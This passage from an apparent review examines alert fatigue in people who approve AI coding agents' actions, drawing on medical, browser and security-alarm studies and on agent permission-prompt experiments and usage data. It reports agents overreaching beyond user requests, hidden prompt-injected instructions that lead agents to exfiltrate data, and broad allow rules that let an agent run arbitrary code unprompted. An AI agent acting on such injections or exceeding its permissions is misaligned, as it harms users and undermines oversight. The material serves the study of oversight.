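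A lower override rate after poor alerts are removed does not show which explanation is right. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital withdrew irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Pharmacists presumably overrode nearly all of the withdrawn alerts, so the rate would have fallen even if nobody had become more attentive. Comparing approval rates before and after adding allow rules to an agent harness has the same problem.

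### Switching alarms off

Some people turn off alarms that bother them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on monitors worn by patients, found 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. According to the review, hospitals in some of these studies deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not sustain the burden.

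*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts a well-known example from computer security. When hackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed tool detected their malicious software and raised an alarm. Security staff in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues say this was not unusual, because most security teams distrust detection tools that give many false alarms and don't want them to disrupt the business. This may be the most relevant case in the older literature for AI classifiers, because the staff kept the alarm but disabled the automatic deletion, which didn't depend on anyone's attention.

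Yet people also put up with alarms that they could easily have reduced. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat whose monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising one threshold and silencing another alarm would have removed many of them, but the nurse didn't change the settings. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on, though the manufacturer requires it.

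Too many flags therefore do not automatically lead to looser settings, which is the third link in the claim. How easy the settings are to loosen probably matters a great deal. A nurse has to know which setting to change and take responsibility for changing it, whereas Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` includes an option to stop asking. Firefox is a closer comparison. In 2013, when users went past a warning about a site's security certificate, the browser saved a permanent exception for that site by default. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found that only about a fifth of the users who clicked through turned this default off.

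### Warnings that people heed

Akhawe and Felt found that users heeded most browser warnings about malicious software and phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords), despite a widespread belief among security specialists that users ignore all warnings. They used data reported by Firefox and Google Chrome on 25.4 million real warnings in May and June 2013. Users of the two browsers clicked through the malicious software and phishing warnings only 9% to 23% of the time.

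The low false-positive rate of these warnings may be part of the reason. Nearly every site on the list that triggered them was dangerous. Certificate warnings are different, because a browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a badly configured server. Users clicked through 33.0% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

Both browsers warned about the same kind of problem, so the false-positive rate probably can't explain a gap that large. Chrome let users past with one click, while Firefox required three. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, while Firefox saved the exception. The repetition could affect the figures as well as the users, since someone who visited the same harmless site every day would add a click to Chrome's total each time but only one to Firefox's. The two browsers also have different users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of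 design. Still, *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports that design improvements had since raised the share of people who heed warnings.

Security analysts disagree about whether false alarms are a problem. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often gave false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a significant issue. To explore the contradiction, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 staff from seven security teams. The "99%" in their title is one analyst's estimate. Most of the alarms behind it were what another analyst called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but there was a legitimate reason for the activity.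 For example, one retailer's system raised an alarm for a database attack whenever the retailer sold a drop table, because `drop table` is also a command that deletes data.

Different definitions of "false positive" could explain much of the disagreement. An analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alarms may say that false positives are no great problem, while a colleague with the same queue says that nearly all of its alarms are false. Under either definition, someone has to deal with the alarm, as with `npm test`.

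Differences between the settings could explain why some people keep responding to warnings and others don't. Phishing warnings are nearly always right, and the students could check the gauge in a second or two. Doctors get thousands of alerts a year, many of them repeats. The studies also measure different things. An override is not necessarily a mistake, and Ancker and colleagues could not tell justified overrides from careless ones. This makes a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people disregard true ones, harder to demonstrate than a high override rate. Of the studies here, only the gauge experiment compared responses to true alarms under different false-alarm rates. It found that when false alarms were more common, people responded to true alarms more slowly and accepted slightly fewer of them.

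### From patients and web pages to commands

People supervising AI agents can get as many alarms as intensive care staff, but the decisions they make are more like those of people responding to browser warnings. Most people see few security warnings in a normal day, and Vance and colleagues criticise earlier laboratory studies for showing unrealistically many in one sitting. That objection is weaker for permission prompts, because a developer who approves each action by hand can easily get dozens in an afternoon. The experiments with rapid repetition may therefore apply better to her than to the web users they were designed to study.

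A permission prompt interrupts an action the developer wants to happen, much as a browser warning interrupts a user trying to reach a website. A heart alarm, by contrast, alerts a nurse to a patient she is there to look after. Doctors' reminders can also interrupt their work when they arrive at the wrong moment. One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that an alert on opening a patient's chart was not a priority because the doctor had opened it "with a very specific goal". Technical skill may not make users more likely to heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt found signs that skilled users ignored browser warnings more often, though they identified skilled users only by their choice of test versions of the browser.

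Pressure to finish a task can also distort experiments. In one laboratory study of certificate warnings that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through the warnings, because they felt safe or wanted to complete the task. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those who used their own bank passwords did. Experiments with AI agents could likewise exaggerate carelessness if participants have nothing of their own at risk.

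Checking a command can be much harder than checking an alarm. The students needed about an extra second to read their gauge. To judge `python3 setup.py`, a developer has to open the script and work out what it does, which may take several minutes while the agent waits. Hospital alarms are sometimes hard to check too. Drew and colleagues found false alarms that could be identified from only one of seven heart traces, and the bedside screen often didn't display that trace. If people skip checks because checking is slow, the gauge experiment probably understates how much false alarms weaken the review of agents.

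The older studies have no equivalent of an agent trying again after a refusal. A user who heeds a browser warning leaves the site, and the danger is over. An agent that can't run one command may look for another way to do the same thing. This should make refusing easier for the developer, because saying no doesn't have to end the task. But the agent's next attempt may bring another prompt for her to read, or it may use a command that no rule covers and run without asking her. A study that counted only her first answer would record a dangerous deletion as stopped even if the agent deleted the files another way a minute later.

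## Controlled experiments with people who approve agent actions

Few researchers have run experiments on people who approve an agent's actions, and all the studies are recent. Anthropic ran by far the largest, with 1,053 participants, and published it in August 2026 alongside its decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. The study is the best evidence so far that people approve permission prompts for dangerous actions, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so because they are tired of prompts.

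### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval never ran anything harmful. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with how auto mode's classifier handled the same commands.

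The planted command had a known right answer, unlike most requests in an ordinary approval log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends using the same technique in everyday oversight, by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the reviewer still catches them.

Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone blocked 6, which means that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

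| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way, so luck can't explain the gap.

Adding a tester to the classifier would have stopped very few more commands. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. This fits Sorkin and Woods's model, in which the machine and its operator tend to miss some of the same things, although the 5% figure is based on only six commands.

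The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study. The classifier's false-positive rate has to come from other tests.

### How much of the failure is fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This steep fall is consistent with fatigue, but testers blocked few dangerous commands even at the start. If they had blocked 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for roughly 36, or 4%, of the 910 dangerous commands they approved.

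This calculation may understate fatigue because testers aren't necessarily fresh early in a session. Anthropic does not say how many prompts "early" covers, and Anderson and colleagues found that the brain's response to a warning dropped sharply at the second exposure. Testers who already used coding agents may also have started with a habit of approving prompts.

The 5% figure is also less certain than the overall average of 13.6%. If testers never did better than 17% at any stage, that average means at most about 28% of them met the dangerous command after 50 prompts. The 5% would then be based on fewer than 20 refusals.

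A bigger problem with reading the fall as fatigue is that Anthropic does not say whether the researchers randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If they inserted it after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be those who clicked fastest, and they might have approved the command at the fifth prompt too. The block rate would then fall as the number of prompts rose, even if nobody became tired. A randomly assigned group that saw few prompts throughout would have helped to separate these explanations, but Anthropic does not mention one.

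If the fall is real, it still matters for the theory. Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything when fresh and never less than 20%, so even its lowest rate is higher than that of Anthropic's testers early in a session. In the earlier worked example, the strict monitor raised about 102 flags and the lenient one about 7. If reviewers rejected 17% of dangerous flags up to the fiftieth and 5% after that, the overall catch rate would be about 11% with the strict monitor and 14% with the lenient one. The lenient monitor would still do better, but both rates are far below the 80% it would stop by blocking actions without asking anyone.

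### Testers with nothing to lose

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The counts could still be correct, but several features of the design may have favoured the classifier.

The testers had nothing at stake in the environment, and could somewhat reasonably have assumed that a command would do no harm on a vendor's test machine. In the study of certificate warnings described earlier, people who used their own bank passwords clicked through the warnings about a third less often than participants overall. If real stakes reduced the testers' approvals by the same proportion, they would have approved about 59% of the dangerous commands instead of 86%. That is still more than five times the classifier's 11%, so low stakes probably explain part of the gap but not most of it.

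It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's users. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart.

Anthropic does not list the dangerous commands or say how many different ones it used. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request should catch a command unrelated to the task fairly easily. Deleting the wrong branches after a vague request to clean up is harder to judge, and the 89% may not carry over to such cases.

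The software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded to the study on his blog the day after Anthropic published it. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He worried more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims to have reduced it. His example was a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a program that also steals the user's data. Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. A person reading the prompt might not do much better, because the command looks like ordinary setup.

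### Dangerous requests that look harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how people handle requests whose danger depends on what the agent did earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

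The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four versions of the approval prompt. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that violated the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
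| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the simplest prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Twelve decisions are too few for fatigue to explain this, and many people probably lacked the information they needed. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Reorganising the same facts may have helped a little more, but after statistical adjustment the estimate ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

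The better prompts took about twice as long to answer. A developer who gets 100 prompts would spend about 27 minutes on them with the short description and 55 minutes with the version organised around consequences. More informative prompts therefore increase the time lost to each false positive, and the experiment was too short to show whether people would keep reading them.

Anthropic's testers blocked only 14% of dangerous requests. Missing information is a poor explanation, because the dangerous command was on the screen. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers blocked 45% even with the simplest prompt, but they had nothing to do except review requests, half of which were bad. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and met one planted command among many routine prompts, which is closer to a developer's situation. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether distraction or the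 rarity of danger lowered the blocking rate more.

### Fewer prompts without more blocking

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing whether removing needless prompts makes people more careful. The analysis covered 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the tasks required. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

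One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and passed some on for a decision. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each kind, participants chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

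| | Approval of every action | Model review first | Rules written by the user |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

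The model let 8 required actions run and sent 10 actions to people for approval, including all 7 cases of overreach. The first two groups therefore saw the same 7 cases of overreach, but the first group also saw 11 needless prompts, while the second saw 3. If overreach counts as the dangerous class, the false-positive rate was 100% for the first group and 27% for the second.

The second group, which saw fewer prompts, blocked slightly less overreach than the first, though it should have blocked more if needless prompts had made people careless. Yan gives no confidence interval for this difference of about six points. The intervals for the other comparisons extend 11 or 12 points in each direction, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from fewer prompts. The second group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds against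 8, perhaps because more of its prompts were hard to decide.

This is evidence against the idea that any reduction in false alarms makes reviewers more careful. It is only weak evidence against fatigue over a long working day, because participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes and saw at most 18 prompts. Anthropic's low figure came from testers who had already seen at least 50.

After adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). It also blocked about 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

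The rules themselves let little overreach through automatically. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "go ahead" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions that this group faced, the rules blocked 31 automatically and let 15 run. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants therefore explicitly approved 90% of the overreach that went through.

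It is unclear from Yan's data why this group approved so much. People who chose "never" got no prompts for that kind of action, so the prompts went disproportionately to those with fewer objections. But that doesn't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes automatic blocks. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, including those who blocked the least. What participants said beforehand was also a poor guide to what they approved. In 56 cases, a participant had said that the assistant should never take that kind of action, but had set the rule to "ask first". When prompted, participants approved 24 of the 56 actions.

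Some overreach posed little danger. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted it to. Without that action, the approval rates for overreach fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order. Recruitment was not fully random, because Yan later added participants only to the group with its own rules. Among the people recruited before that, this group fell short of the per-action approval group by slightly more, 25 points.

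### When an interruption saves time

Needless confirmation prompts waste time, and checking too late can too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when an agent should pause for confirmation to finish a task correctly as fast as possible.

In their model, each step has some probability of being correct, and one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. The chance that a stretch of steps is all correct is the product of the individual probabilities. For a video-game task with 16 steps and 93% accuracy per step, it is about 31%. Each check takes the user a few seconds. If a check reveals an error, the user has to find the first mistake since the last check, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes the work. With more frequent checks, the user spends more time confirming steps but less time searching for mistakes and waiting for work to be redone. The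 method works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people from a university community to supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played the game. Participants did each kind of task once with the scheduled checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Only a minority agreed that the checkpoints disrupted the work.

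These results qualify the first step in the argument about over-flagging, because interruptions can save time when they catch mistakes. They often caught mistakes in this experiment, since six of every seven trials contained an error. The checkpoints shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late, because the user had spent the earlier checks confirming correct work. A permission monitor is usually closer to the late-error case, since nearly every action it flags is harmless.

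The experiment did not include a group that confirmed every step, so it didn't measure the burden of excessive prompting. One of the eight people in a preliminary study said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. Zhou and colleagues measured time and the repair of ordinary mistakes, but not whether people approved dangerous actions. Their model counts only time, so it would need a separate penalty for mistakes the agent can't fix by redoing its work, such as a permanent deletion.

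### The missing experiment on switching off

No published experiment appears to have measured how many people switch off agent monitors with different false-positive rates. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on the timing and granularity of permission decisions, including Zhou's and Yan's experiments, but cites no such study. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes an experiment with 303 people that compared a single disclaimer, a persistent reminder and a dialog that interrupted work when the agent's output looked suspicious. It did not vary how often the warnings were wrong. Turan proposes measuring fatigue in real reviewers, which would replace the assumed curve in the simulation but would not show whether reviewers abandon the monitor.

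Yan's participants could reduce prompts, but they did so for only 10 of their 140 rules. They wrote the rules before the assistant had asked them anything, so they had no reason yet to be annoyed, and they couldn't change the rules afterwards. So no experiment with AI agents has directly tested the third link in the argument, that too many prompts lead people to loosen their settings. The evidence for it comes from usage records and developers' own accounts of what they do.

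Such an experiment could be fairly small. If two monitors led to overall catch rates of 17% and 5%, the same as Anthropic's early and late figures, a little over 100 people per group would be enough to detect the difference about 80% of the time. Researchers could use Anthropic's method of changing only the text of the prompt, which lets people safely work on their own projects. But the experiment would probably have to last for days or weeks, because someone who tolerates the prompts for an hour may switch them off after a few days.

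Researchers would also have to compare everyone originally assigned to each monitor, and count a dangerous action as missed if the user had already switched the monitor off. People who keep a very strict monitor on are probably more careful than those who turn it off, so testing only the people who still saw prompts would make the strict monitor look better than it is.

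## Usage records of approvals, loosened settings and code review

Experiments with agent monitors have been short, and in most of them the researchers set the tasks. Usage records cover people who work on their own projects for months and can change their settings at any time. Anthropic has published several sets of figures from Claude Code, and outside researchers have collected settings files and code reviews from GitHub. Because nobody planted dangerous requests in these records, they show what users decided but seldom whether those decisions were right.

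### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post introducing auto mode earlier in 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and said that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex. Both figures cover rule-based prompts that a person answered, not decisions by an AI classifier.

A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. One user reads every prompt. Another skims them and says no mainly when the agent seems to be wasting time.

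| | Careful user | Careless user |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Dangerous requests rejected, out of 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Harmless requests rejected, out of 9,900 | 200 | 295 |
| Share of all prompts approved | 97% | 97% |

The approval rate is a very poor measure of attention. The two users have the same approval rate, even though the careless one lets through 95 dangerous actions and the careful one lets through none. If they rejected the same number of harmless requests, their rates would still differ by less than one percentage point, because only 1% of the requests are dangerous.

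Dangerous actions may well be about this rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude judged 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents through the company's API to be irreversible. This is only a rough guide, because an irreversible action such as emailing a customer may be exactly what the user wanted, and many of those agents weren't writing software. Most reads also don't trigger permission prompts, so the dangerous share of prompts could be higher than the dangerous share of actions.

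The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is no easier to interpret. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the share of prompts users rejected fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The mix of users and prompts also changed. Users who reject many requests may have moved to auto mode, which would raise the approval rate among those who stayed. Saved allow rules lower the rate because they remove routine requests that everyone approves.

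### Why users reject more plans

In the same August post, Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users don't simply accept whatever Claude Code presents.

The gap of 36 points could arise without careless approvals, because a plan contains many choices and a user may reject it over any one of them. If each choice independently had a 3% chance of being unacceptable, a plan with 16 choices would be unacceptable about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). A user who was equally attentive to commands and plans could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

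Users also care about different things in a plan than in a command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what commands to run. Someone who has left the choice of commands to Claude has little reason to reject one unless it looks harmful, but may have strong views on a plan even if nothing in it is dangerous.

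The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who ask for a plan before editing starts have chosen to review one, while Manual mode shows permission prompts whether or not users want them.

Comparing rejection rates for risky and routine commands would be more useful. An overall rate of 3% would be no concern if users rejected half of all requests to delete shared branches and almost no requests to run tests, but it would be alarming if they rejected 3% of both. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who approved most of the planted dangerous commands, points towards the alarming case, but the published usage figures don't separate risky prompts from routine ones.

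### From one saved rule to no prompts at all

Anthropic also counted how many people had loosened their settings as of June 2026. The table lists the changes roughly from the smallest loosening to the largest. An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a particular language, such as Python.

| Step | How common it was | Prompts that disappear |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| An allow rule for shell commands of some kind | 49.5% of active command-line users | Those for commands that match the rule |
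| An allow rule for an interpreter | 43% | Those for any program in that language |
| An allow rule for every shell command | 5% | Those for all shell commands |
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command, or bypass mode, at least once | 62% of users | Anything from one command's prompts to nearly all prompts |
| Bypass mode from the start of the session | 25% of interactive sessions | Nearly all |

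The interpreter rules matter most here because they look narrow but let the agent run any code it writes. Suppose a developer is tired of approving `python report.py`, which produces a weekly sales report, so she allows every command that begins with `python`. Later, to tidy the project, the agent writes and runs `tidy.py`, a script that deletes old data files and uploads a copy of them to an outside server. The command `python tidy.py` matches her rule, so the harness runs it without a prompt, even if she has a deny rule for `rm`. The agent doesn't need a separate file either, because `python -c` accepts a whole program as part of the command. This is why Anthropic describes such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command.

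It isn't clear what the 43% and 5% are percentages of. If Anthropic means all active command-line users, the two groups add up to 48% of users. Since 49.5% have any allow rule, almost everyone who has one has an extremely broad one. If Anthropic means only users who have a rule, then about 21% of all active users have an interpreter rule and 2.5% allow everything.

An outside count fits the second reading somewhat better. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. A rule allowing any Python command appeared in 14.5% of the files, one for Node.js (which runs JavaScript) in 14.4%, and one letting the agent start a shell and run anything in 2.6%. Even if no file had both a Python and a Node.js rule, only 29% of files would have either, whereas the first reading requires 87% of the people who have any rule to have an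 interpreter rule.

But the two counts differ in other ways. UpGuard counts files, each covering one project, while Anthropic counts users, so a person with five projects appears in Anthropic's total if even one of them has a Python rule. UpGuard's files date from January 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic says the share of users with loosened rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Developers normally keep these files out of public repositories, so those who published them may be less careful than most, or may mainly have been working on hobby projects.

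Some of UpGuard's other numbers are more worrying than the Python ones. In 22.2% of the files, the user had allowed every form of `rm`, which removed prompts for deletion, the kind of action for which a prompt is most useful. In 19.7%, the user had allowed every `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server. UpGuard's warning about `find`, which 29.0% of files allowed, is partly out of date. The command searches for files, but one of its options runs any other command on whatever it finds. According to Anthropic, a general rule for `find` in current versions no longer covers the options that run commands or delete files, so the harness still prompts for those. Vendors can therefore narrow a rule that is too broad without the user having to do anything.

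Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. Deny rules are among the few checks that Anthropic leaves on in bypass mode, so their absence matters for anyone who later turns it on. The true share of users with deny rules is probably higher, since UpGuard looked only at the local file where Claude Code saves rules from prompts, and users who write deny rules by hand may well put them in a different settings file.

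The 62% in Anthropic's table includes both users who chose "don't ask again" for a single command, such as `npm test`, and users who switched off nearly every prompt, so we can't tell from it how many people have ever used bypass mode. Allowing one harmless command may not weaken oversight at all, because a larger share of the developer's remaining prompts will be worth reading.

The last row counts sessions rather than people, so the 25% could come from a fairly small group of heavy users. For example, if a tenth of users started every session in bypass mode, and each ran three times as many sessions as other users, they would account for a quarter of all sessions.

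### Settings last longer than fatigue

Attention can recover at least partly overnight, as the five-day experiment with security warnings showed, but a saved rule stays in place. A user's approval of file edits lasts only until the session ends. Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command, however, applies "permanently per project directory and command", according to Anthropic's documentation, so one impatient click can remove a prompt for months.

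Rules that effectively let an agent run arbitrary code also accumulate because each is easy to add for some short-lived reason, according to the documentation for Apache Magpie, a software framework with a tool for auditing agents' permission settings. Claude Code's documentation says that when a user chooses "don't ask again" for a chain of commands, it saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Auto mode doesn't delete the broad rules it suspends, so the old Python rule applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

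None of this shows that false alarms caused the loosening. Anthropic says that many users set up blanket rules "for convenience", which may or may not mean fatigue. The company's August post says that the payroll firm Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely, but this is a vendor's summary of a customer's experience in an announcement of auto mode. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide that grades its claims by how well they are supported, says that harmless requests push people towards the permissive mode. It marks this claim as "seen once" and only "believed", while it marks its claims about how an approval request should behave as "tested".

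Records like Anthropic's could provide a better test. Some users get many more prompts than others in their first week because of the language they work in or the commands their projects need. If over-flagging leads people to loosen their settings, those users should turn on bypass mode sooner than others doing equally risky work. The change of default in August 2026 allows another test. If prompts drive people to bypass mode, new users who start in auto mode should be less likely to switch to bypass mode than those who started under the old default.

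### Experienced users interrupt more often

The best case against reading all this as a loss of oversight comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy. Users who had run fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during a turn, which is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

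Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it runs, so they can object at the prompt and rarely have to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, a low number of approvals is little evidence about oversight, which depends on whether the user is in a position to intervene. The agent also contributes to oversight by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

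This is a reasonable account of ordinary software work, where mistakes show up in failed tests and version control can undo most of them. A developer who reads a summary of the changes every ten minutes may supervise better than one who approves 60 commands without reading them. This account also fits the finding that people keep most planning decisions for themselves. They may be concentrating on the work where their judgement is most useful.

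The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, however, because Anthropic reports both rates for experienced users as a group and doesn't say how often people interrupted the agent in sessions that ran without approvals. More than half of experienced users' sessions still involved some manual approval, and the additional interruptions could have come from those.

Turns may also get longer as users gain experience, which gives them more actions to interrupt. Anthropic's later study of expertise found that each message from a novice led to about five actions, and each message from an expert to about 12. That study rated people's knowledge of the task, not how long they had used Claude Code. But if turns lengthen by a similar amount as people gain experience with Claude Code, interruptions would fall slightly, from about one per 100 actions to about one per 130. Anthropic also mentions that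 experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input.

The increase in interruptions can look large or small, because the rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without one. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote of the same figures that experienced users grant more freedom "but don't intervene much more often".

Claude sorted a large sample of interruptions by cause. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other people had received enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action, possibly because dangerous actions are rare. The interruptions are therefore mostly evidence that people steer the work, and only indirect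 evidence that they would catch a serious mistake.

Users also cannot always interrupt in time. They can stop an agent that has spent five minutes on the wrong approach, but an interruption comes too late for a command that deletes a database in half a second. The longest turns are the hardest to watch, because the user may well have left her desk. Half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

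The study provides little evidence for or against fatigue. The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Few people use a coding agent that heavily, and those who do may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start. Although manual mode was still the default, people with fewer than 50 sessions were already skipping all approvals in a fifth of them. Some were probably tired of the prompts by then, but others must have arrived intending to avoid them.

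### Reviewers of agents' code approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows the same human reviewers over time to study how they treat pull requests written by AI agents. It uses a public collection of reviews from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and covers the 400 people who had reviewed agents' pull requests ten or more times. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in the first seven months of 2025. Most of the pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor, and under 2% of the reviews were of pull requests from Claude Code.

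Yu and colleagues sorted each reviewer's reviews by date and split them in half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest. They also divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time.

| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
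| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of such comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The comparison of halves is more reliable than the larger gap in this table because it sets each reviewer against herself. The busiest reviewers may be over-represented in the most experienced tenth, depending on how the groups were formed. Even at the end, most of the reviews withheld approval, whereas 97% of permission prompts were approved.

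The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. This is mostly waiting time, so it doesn't show that people read more slowly or more carefully. Reviewers may have had more pull requests to get through, or left the agents' work until last.

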